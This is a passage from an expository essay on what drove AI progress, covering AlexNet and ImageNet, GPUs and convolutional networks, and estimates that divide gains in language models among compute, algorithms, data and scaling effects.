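The history supports the claim about preparation better than the claim about narrowing. Koch and Peterson themselves say that for about 25 years benchmarks coexisted with many different methods, including decision trees, Bayesian models and support vector machines, so benchmarks alone did not produce a monoculture. Researchers may have left the other methods mainly because neural networks worked better once enough data and computing power were available. We cannot tell from the publication counts whether the field neglected good alternatives or correctly abandoned weaker ones, because few people gave the alternatives comparable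 money and machines after 2013.

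## Image recognition and the 2012 ImageNet result

Computer vision researchers also adopted shared tests, and the result of one in 2012 led most of them to change their methods. In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each picture. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, missed the correct category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They combined a type of network from the 1980s with graphics cards made for video games and a new collection of labelled photographs.

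### How a convolutional network works

Rosenblatt's perceptron could not recognise a familiar shape in a new position. A convolutional network largely avoids this problem by using the same weights at every position. The network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the brightness values under the filter by the matching weights and adds the results.

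Suppose a filter has two weights, −1 and 1, and a row of the picture has brightness values of 2, 2, 9 and 9. The filter gives 0, then 7, then 0, and the 7 marks the edge between dark and light. If the edge moves one place along the row, so does the 7.

A typical network has several kinds of layer:

1. A convolutional layer applies many filters. Each produces a map that shows where its pattern occurs.
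2. A pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small region of a map, so the exact position of a pattern matters less.
3. More convolutional layers apply filters to these maps and respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and larger shapes.
4. Fully connected layers combine the final maps into a score for each category.

Backpropagation sets the weights in every filter, so nobody has to design the filters by hand. Sharing weights also makes the network much smaller. AlexNet's first layer takes in 150,528 numbers and produces 290,400, using 96 filters that total 34,848 weights. Connecting every input to every output with a separate weight would have required about 44 billion weights.

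Kunihiko Fukushima built an early network of this kind in 1980, and Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs later trained similar ones with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that NCR put this technology into its cheque-reading machines in 1996. The networks did much worse on larger and more complex pictures.

### Graphics processors before 2012

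A graphics processor (GPU) has hundreds of small processing units, which suit a convolutional network because it repeats the same multiplications at thousands of positions. A few teams ran neural networks on GPUs from about 2005, but at first they had to rewrite each calculation as a set of drawing operations. Nvidia then introduced CUDA, which let programmers control its GPUs with a language similar to C. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped scientists would use CUDA for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and was not thinking specifically about neural networks.

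In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) reported that large networks trained up to 70 times faster on a graphics card than on a dual-core processor. A network with 45 million weights could process a million examples in 29 minutes instead of more than a day. These networks learned from unlabelled pictures, using a method other than backpropagation.

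A Swiss group in Lugano then used a graphics card to set a record with an old method. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained a network without convolution, using ordinary backpropagation. The network misread 35 of the 10,000 digits in a standard test, while the best earlier method, which was more complicated, misread 39. Training took 114.5 hours on one card and would have taken about six months on an ordinary processor, which was about 40 times slower. The group concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

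They had a good case for handwritten digits, but they also needed a nearly endless supply of training examples, which they created by randomly stretching and tilting the digits before each pass. A tilted 7 is still a 7, so the label stays correct. However, in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) found that rotating and stretching pictures of three-dimensional objects seemed to make the network worse at recognising new ones.

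### How Fei-Fei Li's team built ImageNet

When Fei-Fei Li became an assistant professor at Princeton University in January 2007, she had already assembled a collection of 9,000 pictures in 101 categories and had noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied collections. She now planned a collection that would cover almost every kind of object that people commonly encounter. She took about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller had started in 1985.

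Li's team used image search engines to find candidate pictures for each category, and people then checked them. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to check them all. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's service for hiring people online to do small tasks, cut this to two years. Li's laboratory paid three people to look at each of the 14 million pictures in the final collection, which comes to at least 42 million judgements.

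A mentor told Li that she had "taken this idea way too far". Other colleagues doubted that the programs of the time would benefit from so many pictures. Building a dataset also did little for a researcher's reputation. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) quotes one of the project's former graduate students, Olga Russakovsky, as saying that "prestige comes from building models". When Li presented ImageNet at a conference in 2009, the organisers gave it a poster instead of a talk.

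The first two contests seemed to prove the doubters right. Support vector machines, which separate categories by drawing a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, won in 2010 and 2011. The 2010 winner was only slightly better than existing programs, and the 2011 winner barely improved on it. Fewer teams entered in 2011, and Li began to wonder if ImageNet was too hard for most algorithms.

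### What AlexNet added

AlexNet had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with 60 million adjustable weights. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers but only 60,000 weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs, going through the set about 90 times. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. Each card had three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they split the filters evenly between them.

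The winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. A single AlexNet had a rate of 18.2%, still eight percentage points better than the runner-up, which also averaged several programs. Two of the seven networks had an extra layer and were first trained on the full ImageNet collection. One of these reached 16.6% by itself, so more data probably helped even a network that already had over a million examples.

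The main difficulty was overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples without learning patterns that apply to new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues countered it with data augmentation and dropout. For data augmentation, they cut random 224-by-224-pixel squares from 256-by-256-pixel pictures and used mirror images, which multiplied the number of possible examples by 32 × 32 × 2, or 2,048. They also altered the colours slightly. Dropout switches off each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half each time the network processes a training example, so the remaining units have to work without relying on particular neighbours.

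Krizhevsky and colleagues also measured how much several features reduced the error. The table gives the reductions in percentage points for the network's first guess and its top five guesses.

| Feature | First guess | Five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One of the middle convolutional layers | About 2 | Not given |
| A second card and twice as many filters per layer | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging predictions over ten crops of each test picture | 1.5 | 1.3 |
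| Adjusting each output to the strength of nearby filters' outputs | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Random colour changes in training | More than 1 | Not given |
| Overlapping pooling regions | 0.4 | 0.3 |

On an earlier version of the test, AlexNet's first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the best published rival. No feature in the table accounts for more than about a quarter of this gap. The table may omit the most important features, because Krizhevsky and colleagues gave no figures for dropout or cropping. They reported substantial overfitting when they left out either one, and wrote that without cropping they would have had to use much smaller networks.

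AlexNet's creators thought their most important design choice was a simpler kind of unit. It outputs the total of its weighted inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise, instead of following an S-shaped curve. In a small test network, this made training six times faster. If AlexNet gained as much, the older kind of unit would have lengthened its training from less than a week to about a month.

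### Removing the cards, the dataset or the method

Training AlexNet on a quad-core processor of the time, without graphics cards, would have taken at least 38 days. The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* estimates that the training took about 6.5 × 10^17 operations, and such a processor could perform at most about 0.2 trillion a second. Real programs ran slower than that. The Lugano group's GPU program was 10 to 60 times as fast as its version for ordinary processors, which suggests that AlexNet would have taken between four months and nearly two years. Understanding AI states that the cards made training "hundreds of times faster", which looks too high. But even 38 days per run would have severely slowed the work, since Krizhevsky and colleagues had to train many versions to find a design that worked.

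Without GPUs, a rich company could have trained a large neural network on a cluster of ordinary computers. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) describes the cat-recognising network that Google ran on 16,000 processor cores. The network learned from unlabelled frames of YouTube videos, so it is not a direct substitute for AlexNet, but it shows that very large neural networks were possible without GPUs. The breakthrough would probably still have come without them, a little later and from a company rather than a professor and two students.

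Evidence that the dataset mattered comes from the Lugano group's 2011 paper. Cireşan and colleagues had convolutional networks and some GTX 580 cards, the model used for the 2012 ImageNet result, but only small collections of pictures. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten categories, their error rate of 19.51% beat the previous record by only 0.89 points. Tripling the number of filters in each layer lowered the error by just 0.75 points, although each pass through the data took nearly five times as long. Quadrupling the number gave no further gain. By contrast, randomly shifting the training pictures by up to 5% cut the error from 28.87% to 20.26%. More varied examples helped far more than a bigger network, so data was the bottleneck on this task.

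Cireşan and colleagues called their networks the best available image recognisers if there was a large enough labelled dataset. Krizhevsky and colleagues later agreed that data was needed, calling ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient" in an epilogue. Their view carries some weight because they were crediting someone else's work.

ImageNet also provided a test that was hard to dismiss. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) observe in *Neurons Spike Back* that good results on handwritten digits had not ended support for rival methods. ImageNet would have been hard to build much earlier because Li relied on web image search and a large online workforce, neither of which faster chips alone would have provided.

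The 2010 and 2011 contests show how slowly image recognition was improving without neural networks. Entrants had the photographs and could have bought the graphics cards that AlexNet later used, yet the lowest published error rate on the 2010 test fell only from 28.2% to 25.7% before AlexNet reduced it to 17%. The earlier programs relied on features that experts had designed over many years, such as ways of describing edges and corners. Somebody might eventually have found a better way to use a million pictures with these features, but two years of competition had produced little sign of it.

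AlexNet needed algorithms, data and hardware that had become available at different times. By 2012, LeCun's convolutional networks were more than twenty years old. ImageNet appeared in 2009, and the Lugano group was using GTX 580 GPUs by January 2011. Hardware and data best explain why the result could not have come much before 2011. The remaining delay of a year or more is easier to explain by how few researchers still thought neural networks worth trying.

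The 2012 ImageNet result is the best evidence so far for the effect of cheap computing, as distinct from big budgets. Gamers had created a mass market for graphics cards, and a university team needed only two of them to train its winning network.

### Progress after AlexNet

Vision researchers switched to deep neural networks within a year or two of the 2012 result, and by 2015 the error rate had fallen by another factor of three. Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute this drop to better hardware, more layers and many technical advances, but do not say how much each contributed.

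Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The requirement therefore halved about every 15 months. A doubling of price-performance every two years would have given only an 11-fold gain over the same period.

The 44-fold reduction would bring AlexNet's training down to about 1.5 × 10^16 operations. A quad-core processor of 2012 could have done that in less than a day at its peak speed, so nobody would have needed GPUs to win the contest with the methods of 2019. But researchers discovered those methods by running many experiments on GPUs. Modern chess programs depend on fast machines in the same indirect way.

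Erdil and Besiroglu divided the progress on ImageNet among compute, data and algorithms by fitting a statistical model to published results. Using Shapley values, they gave algorithms and compute roughly equal credit. They also found that better algorithms mostly reduced the need for compute rather than data. They estimated that the compute required halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of four to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months would reduce the compute required more than 600-fold. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold reduction, which is equivalent to halving about every 15 months. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because 15 months is within the confidence interval and Hernandez and Brown used a single, fairly easy target.

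Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the rate of algorithmic progress in language models can depend heavily on the older method chosen for comparison. If the same is true of vision, neither figure is a fixed rate for the whole field.

### How neural-network research survived

In the 1990s, most AI researchers who gave up on hand-written rules turned to probability before neural networks. Haigh gives a leading role to Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, who developed Bayesian networks, which connect uncertain beliefs and update their probabilities as evidence arrives. A 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made probabilistic methods part of a standard AI education, and gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters. Haigh thinks the collapse of the expert systems boom helped, because the loss of faith in older approaches made room for new ones. But the collapse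 also left the field with less money and attention. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999.

Neural network research revived mostly outside the elite AI laboratories, in psychology and engineering departments and at Bell Labs. Hinton, who was trained in psychology and AI, left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto in part because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. His move helped to make Canada a centre of the field.

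Cardon and colleagues describe a harder period from 1995 to 2007, when conferences rejected papers on neural networks and institutional support was rare. A small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on the networks. The main objection to their work was that training a neural network is not a convex problem. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error, like walking downhill. A support vector machine's error is shaped like a single bowl, so every path down ends at the lowest point, but a neural network's error has many separate hollows, and training may stop in a poor one. Minsky had raised a similar worry when Werbos described backpropagation to him.

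After a major conference turned it down in 2007, the group held its own meeting at a hotel in Vancouver. LeCun accused the field of "convexitis" and presented results in which neural networks beat support vector machines. He argued that a theory that could not explain those results should not be used to judge them. Cardon and colleagues argue that the group won by changing the standard from mathematical guarantees to accurate predictions on large sets of real data. ImageNet was well suited to that standard.

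Their account relies partly on three anonymous interviews, which are vivid but not always accurate. One interviewee describes Krizhevsky, then a graduate student, as "like 17". But their own citation count shows neural network research overtaking symbolic AI in the mid-1990s, just as the supposed winter began. The rejection of neural networks therefore seems to have been strongest in machine learning and computer vision, while people in other fields continued to use and cite them.

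Cardon and colleagues write that the group's only support came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), but they give no amounts. If they are right, CIFAR funded an unpopular method until there was enough computing power and data for it to work well, which American agencies had not done for neural networks in the 1970s. CIFAR's money probably explains much of Toronto's lead, but it is less likely to have been essential to the breakthrough itself, because other groups had other sponsors. The Lugano researchers, funded partly by a Swiss government commission, had fast convolutional networks and suitable graphics cards by early 2011 and could have entered the ImageNet contest.

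## Language models from 2017 to 2025: dividing up the gains

IBM's language models of the 1980s estimated each word from the two before it. By 2016 the best language models were recurrent neural networks, which could draw on much longer stretches of text. A new design, the transformer, began to replace them in 2017, while the compute used to train leading models kept growing several-fold a year. Researchers have since tried to work out how much of the improvement came from each of four sources: the new design, later refinements, better text and scale.

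### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each word it combines the previous state with the new word to calculate the next state, and predicts the following word from that. In a simple recurrent network, information from early words soon fades, because every step rewrites the whole summary. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a memory that the network can protect:

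new memory = f × old memory + i × new information

The gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at each word. After 20 words, 12% of a stored value remains if f stays at 0.9, and 82% remains if it stays at 0.99.

An LSTM can't process the hundredth word of a text until it has processed the first 99, which wastes much of a GPU's capacity for parallel work. Programmers can train on many texts in parallel, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) points out that memory limits how many they can process at once, especially when the texts are long.

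Their transformer has no running summary. It relates words to one another directly, through a calculation called attention. For each word, the network produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then updates the word in four steps:

1. Multiply the word's query by the key of each available word, number by number, and add up the results to get a score for each.
2. Divide the scores by the square root of the length of the lists, so that they don't become too large.
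3. Convert the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with higher scores getting larger weights.
4. Multiply each word's value by its weight and add the results.

Suppose that in "The river burst its bank", leaving aside the other words, the scores for "bank" after step 2 are 2 with "river", 1 with "burst" and 0 with "its". The weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%. The updated "bank" draws mostly on "river", which helps distinguish it from a bank that holds money. The network learns from its training text how to produce queries, keys and values that give useful weights.

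The whole training text is known in advance, so a transformer can do these calculations for every word at once, with later words hidden from each prediction. Numbers added to each word mark its position. When the transformer generates new text, it still has to produce one word at a time.

Attention compares every pair of words, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. By Vaswani and colleagues' formulas, if 512 numbers represent each word, an attention layer needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a 50-word text, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-word text. However, the recurrent layer needs 50 or 5,000 successive steps to process these texts, while the attention layer needs the same number of successive steps for both.

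The first transformers were translation programs. The larger of the two scored 28.4 in English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, more than two points above the best earlier result. It trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs and used about an eighth as much compute as Google's best recurrent system. Parallel processing can't explain the whole improvement. ConvS2S, a competing system based on convolution, also processed all the words of a training text at once. It used about three times as much compute as the smaller transformer but scored 25.2 to the transformer's 27.3. In English-to-French translation, the smaller transformer did worse than competing systems.

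Parallel processing saves time without reducing the number of operations. Most studies of efficiency in language models count only operations, so they leave out how well the transformer suited the available chips, which was part of what made it useful.

### Scaling laws and the Chinchilla correction

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a transformer's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, training text and compute increase. Such relationships, called scaling laws, let a laboratory use small training runs to estimate how well a large one will do and to decide how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text.

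Kaplan's group recommended spending most of any increase on size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this was a mistake, and demonstrated it with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues use a version of DeepMind's formula to measure the cost of the mistake:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

As before, L is the prediction error, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. With ten times as much compute, Kaplan's rule calls for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. Under this formula, L is lowest with a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text.

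The table applies both rules to a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the figure that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023.

| Rule | Weights | Tokens | Error due to limited size | Error due to limited text | Total above 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.094 | 0.433 | 0.526 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.431 |

Under Kaplan's rule, the model is far too large for the amount of text it is trained on. A model with a better balance between size and text could reach the same error of 0.526 with 3.7 times less compute.

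The size of this gain depends heavily on the compute budget. At 10^19 operations, the two rules give nearly the same model and the correction saves about 1% of the compute, but at 10^23 it cuts the compute needed more than sevenfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay of February 2026, suggests that the mistake lasted two years partly because it wasted little compute until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many large, expensive runs. If so, researchers needed more compute to discover the improvement as well as to benefit from it.

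The correction also shows how hard it is to separate the four causes. It counts as algorithmic progress, but it did not change the network's design, and at the 2023 budget it required almost nine times as much text.

### Estimating progress from published results

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute a language model needed to reach a given score at predicting text halved roughly every eight months. Most later work starts from this estimate. They fitted their equation, which treats later models as if they were larger and trained on more text, to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. Each model had been scored on predicting Wikipedia articles or a standard collection of newspaper text. Most of the scores came from published papers, and some came from the researchers' own tests.

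Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Other papers often date this figure from 2012, when the data begin. Actual training compute rose roughly ten-million-fold over the same nine years. The logarithms divide the credit as follows:

| Factor, 2014–2023 | Growth | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 22,000× | 4.34 | 38% |
| Compute | 10 million× | 7.00 | 62% |
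| Effective compute | 220 billion× | 11.34 | 100% |

Ho and colleagues report a million-fold increase in compute in their text but a 17-million-fold increase in a chart. Compute's share of the gains only varies between 58% and 62% depending on which figure is used. Their calculation with Shapley values puts that share at 60–95%.

The efficiency figure is much less certain. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months. Over nine years, halving every 22 months would produce a 30-fold gain, while halving every two months would produce a gain of about 18 million billion. Ho and colleagues consider the fastest rates doubtful and acknowledge that they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain. No one had trained a 2014 design with enough compute to match a 2023 model.

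In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) explains why the equation's assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods could badly distort the result. Laboratories usually test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use. If those with better methods use more text, the equation attributes some of the methods' effect to the text and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less text because their methods need less, the equation underestimates the value of extra text and overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

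Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues overestimate the rate of progress. Their fit gives β, the exponent for data, a value of about 0.04, while experiments that keep the method fixed give about 0.37. Ho and colleagues divide by β to calculate the rate, so a β nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If the whole trend were nine times slower, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to threefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the models in their collection. The objection still shows that published results alone can't settle the question, and Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers choose the method and the compute themselves.

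### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind and published the first results in November 2025. They began with ablation, which means replacing one part of a modern network with an older version, retraining the network and measuring how much more compute it needs. Their test network had only 3.6 million weights. Changing where the network rescales its internal numbers gave a 1.87-fold gain, the largest among refinements of the transformer's design. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, a newer type of unit 1.17-fold, and a change in how the network rescales its numbers 1.09-fold. Different schedules for the size of training corrections made less than a 5% difference.

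Together, the changes from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave the 7.9-fold gain mentioned earlier, less than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying their separate gains. Most of the 7.9-fold gain came from the original transformer. The later changes together gave a 1.33-fold gain, compared with the 3.55-fold expected from multiplying their separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other research for three improvements they had not tested: twofold for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), threefold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain was 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76-fold, which is about 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

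To look for the missing gains, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each design:

error above the minimum = A / C^α

C is the training compute. The exponent α, which determines how quickly the error falls as C grows, was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for transformers like the original. A transformer can therefore match an LSTM trained with compute C using compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.089), or about C^0.75. Its compute advantage grows as C^0.25, which is a factor of about 1.8 for each tenfold increase in C.

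This is scale-dependence. Extending the curves to the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations makes the transformer 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues combine this with the Chinchilla correction and the improvements whose benefit does not depend on scale:

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
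| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues think better data, better tokens, many small innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the difference.

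The small-scale results imply that the original transformer was only about six times as efficient as an LSTM (7.9 divided by 1.33). On a logarithmic scale, that is 30% of its estimated advantage in 2023. The other 70% appeared only because laboratories used more compute. This resembles the SAT experiment, in which about half of the improvement required both new solvers and a new computer.

A single change of this kind can look like steady invention. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that keep the same design but receive more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 newsletter, describes the mistake as crediting new algorithms with gains that come from running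 one earlier innovation at a larger scale.

This may also explain why Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only a 9.6-fold gain. Their equation reduces every transformer's error by the same percentage, so it can't easily capture an advantage that grows with compute. The extra growth probably went into the yearly trend. Ho and colleagues had warned that the benefits of some innovations might depend on scale, and they also tried versions of the equation with changing exponents. Those versions fitted the data about as well.

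The experiments count against both the claim that compute alone drove progress and the idea that algorithms were an independent source of it. LSTMs fell further behind the transformer when both received the same increase in compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which had already separated compute-dependent improvements from compute-independent ones, argued that hardware restrictions would slow language models but could not prevent all gains from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues' figures are compatible with that, but in their reconstruction, gains that need no extra compute come to only 2.6-fold, plus whatever better data contributes.

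### How far the results stretch

The transformers in these scaling experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights. According to a 2026 newsletter post from Epoch AI, the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations. The 352-fold estimate is for 10^22 operations, so it extends the LSTM curve by a factor of more than 100,000. Nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale to check the estimate.

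A small error in an exponent greatly changes the total over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they kept the measured error at 10^16 operations fixed, and from 17-fold to 2.16-million-fold when they did not, though many of the curves in the second case would no longer fit the experiments. In the first version of the paper, the total was 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain under all these assumptions, so that conclusion is more reliable than any of the totals.

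The comparison may overstate the transformer's advantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But the comparison used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling the evidence for scale-dependence conclusive, but it offers a useful extreme case, a model in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and compute. With compute of 10, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 leaves capability at 100. If compute then rises to 100, capability jumps to 10,000. Someone who looked only at the final step would credit the hardware, although capability would have reached only 1,000 without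 the earlier work on algorithms.

### Better data or better models?

Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Patel and Han ran experiments on data. In September 2026, they combined model designs and datasets from different years. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented model. Patel and Han then trained models on many combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 operations for each.

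The researchers compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, and repeated some runs to reduce the effect of chance. They could not use prediction error because a model tends to do well on text that resembles its own training data. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute, compared with 3.7-fold for moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

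The gains from data and recipe were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two gains therefore gives a reasonable total of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total.

The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, drew on far more of the web, and a trained program selected pages likely to improve a model. Because this selection is partly algorithmic, "data" here includes a good deal of engineering.

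These results are consistent with the large gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and the Chinchilla correction saves almost nothing at 10^19 operations. The studies differ more on data. Gundlach and colleagues allowed for a threefold gain from data because most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in one large comparison. The same comparison included a new dataset with a claimed tenfold gain, which is closer to Patel and Han's result.

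Patel and Han give several reasons not to apply their figures to the largest models. Small runs can't measure how well a new design keeps huge ones from breaking down. Data quality may matter less at scale, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may learn even from poor pages. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a large model would have to reuse the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality. Leading laboratories add to this shortage by training smaller models, which are cheaper to run, on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla balance recommends.

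Patel and Han compare early models to sailboats that can carry only the most valuable cargo, and recent ones to container ships that can take almost anything. They did not test synthetic data (text that AI models write for training), but they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall if it can't replace the limited supply of human writing.

A recent recreation of GPT-2 gives a rough check based on real training costs. The sceptical essay reports that OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000 in 2019, while a program called nanochat matched its results on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The essay's guess is that this 600-fold reduction came from cheaper hardware (sixfold, or 28% of the reduction on a logarithmic scale), better learning methods (fivefold, 25%), software tuned to the chips (2.5-fold, 14%) and better data (eightfold, 33%). The breakdown is less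 reliable than the total, because the essay's author has never trained a language model and offers it only as one plausible story.

### Frontier progress and catch-up

Estimates of the yearly rate also differ because some measure progress in matching an earlier result and others measure progress at the frontier. Suppose a laboratory scores 50 on a test using 10^25 operations. A year later, a competitor scores 50 using 10^24, a tenfold reduction in the computation needed to catch up. Meanwhile, the first laboratory has used 4 × 10^25 operations to score 60, which would have taken 12 × 10^25 with its old methods, so progress at the frontier is only threefold.

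Researchers can measure catch-up directly, as Hernandez and Brown did when they tracked the decline in compute needed to match AlexNet. To measure frontier progress, they must estimate what old methods would have achieved with more compute than anyone used on them. Unlike the leader, a laboratory that is catching up knows the result is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the outputs of a stronger model.

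In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. From three families of Meta's Llama models, each using the same methods at several sizes, they calculated that capability rises by 0.168 when the natural logarithm of compute rises by 1. After allowing for compute, the capability of the best models rose by a further 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

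The estimate depends heavily on the choice of model family. It is fivefold for the first Llama family, fourfold for the second and twentyfold for the third. When the researchers tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold. They had too little data to test whether gains depend on scale, so they assumed that they do not.

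MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly the compute needed to reach existing capabilities fell from 2023 to 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, the analysis drew a line through the models that had reached that level with record-low compute. The median line implied a 16-fold gain a year, and a subjectively weighted average implied about 60-fold. Both figures include post-training, the further training that follows pretraining.

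The table gives these estimates as yearly rates. The ranges come from different methods, so their widths are not strictly comparable.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting fixed texts, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Gundlach's reconstruction from scaling experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× with the error at 10^16 operations fixed |
| Small models with old and new recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.9× | Not given |
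| Most capable models on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Models with the best methods on the same benchmarks | 9× | 3–40× |
| Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× for the following year, with 20× most likely |

The Epoch AI newsletter post gives a best guess that efficiency across all training improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This is the personal view of its author, who also worked on the 2024 estimate, not the institute's. The author finds the implications hard to accept. At tenfold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, would be almost a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier, although the two designs look fairly similar.

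Direct comparisons give lower figures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020 but did much better on a broad test of academic knowledge. According to the newsletter post, this implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Benchmark results can also exaggerate progress if developers train their models specifically for the tests.

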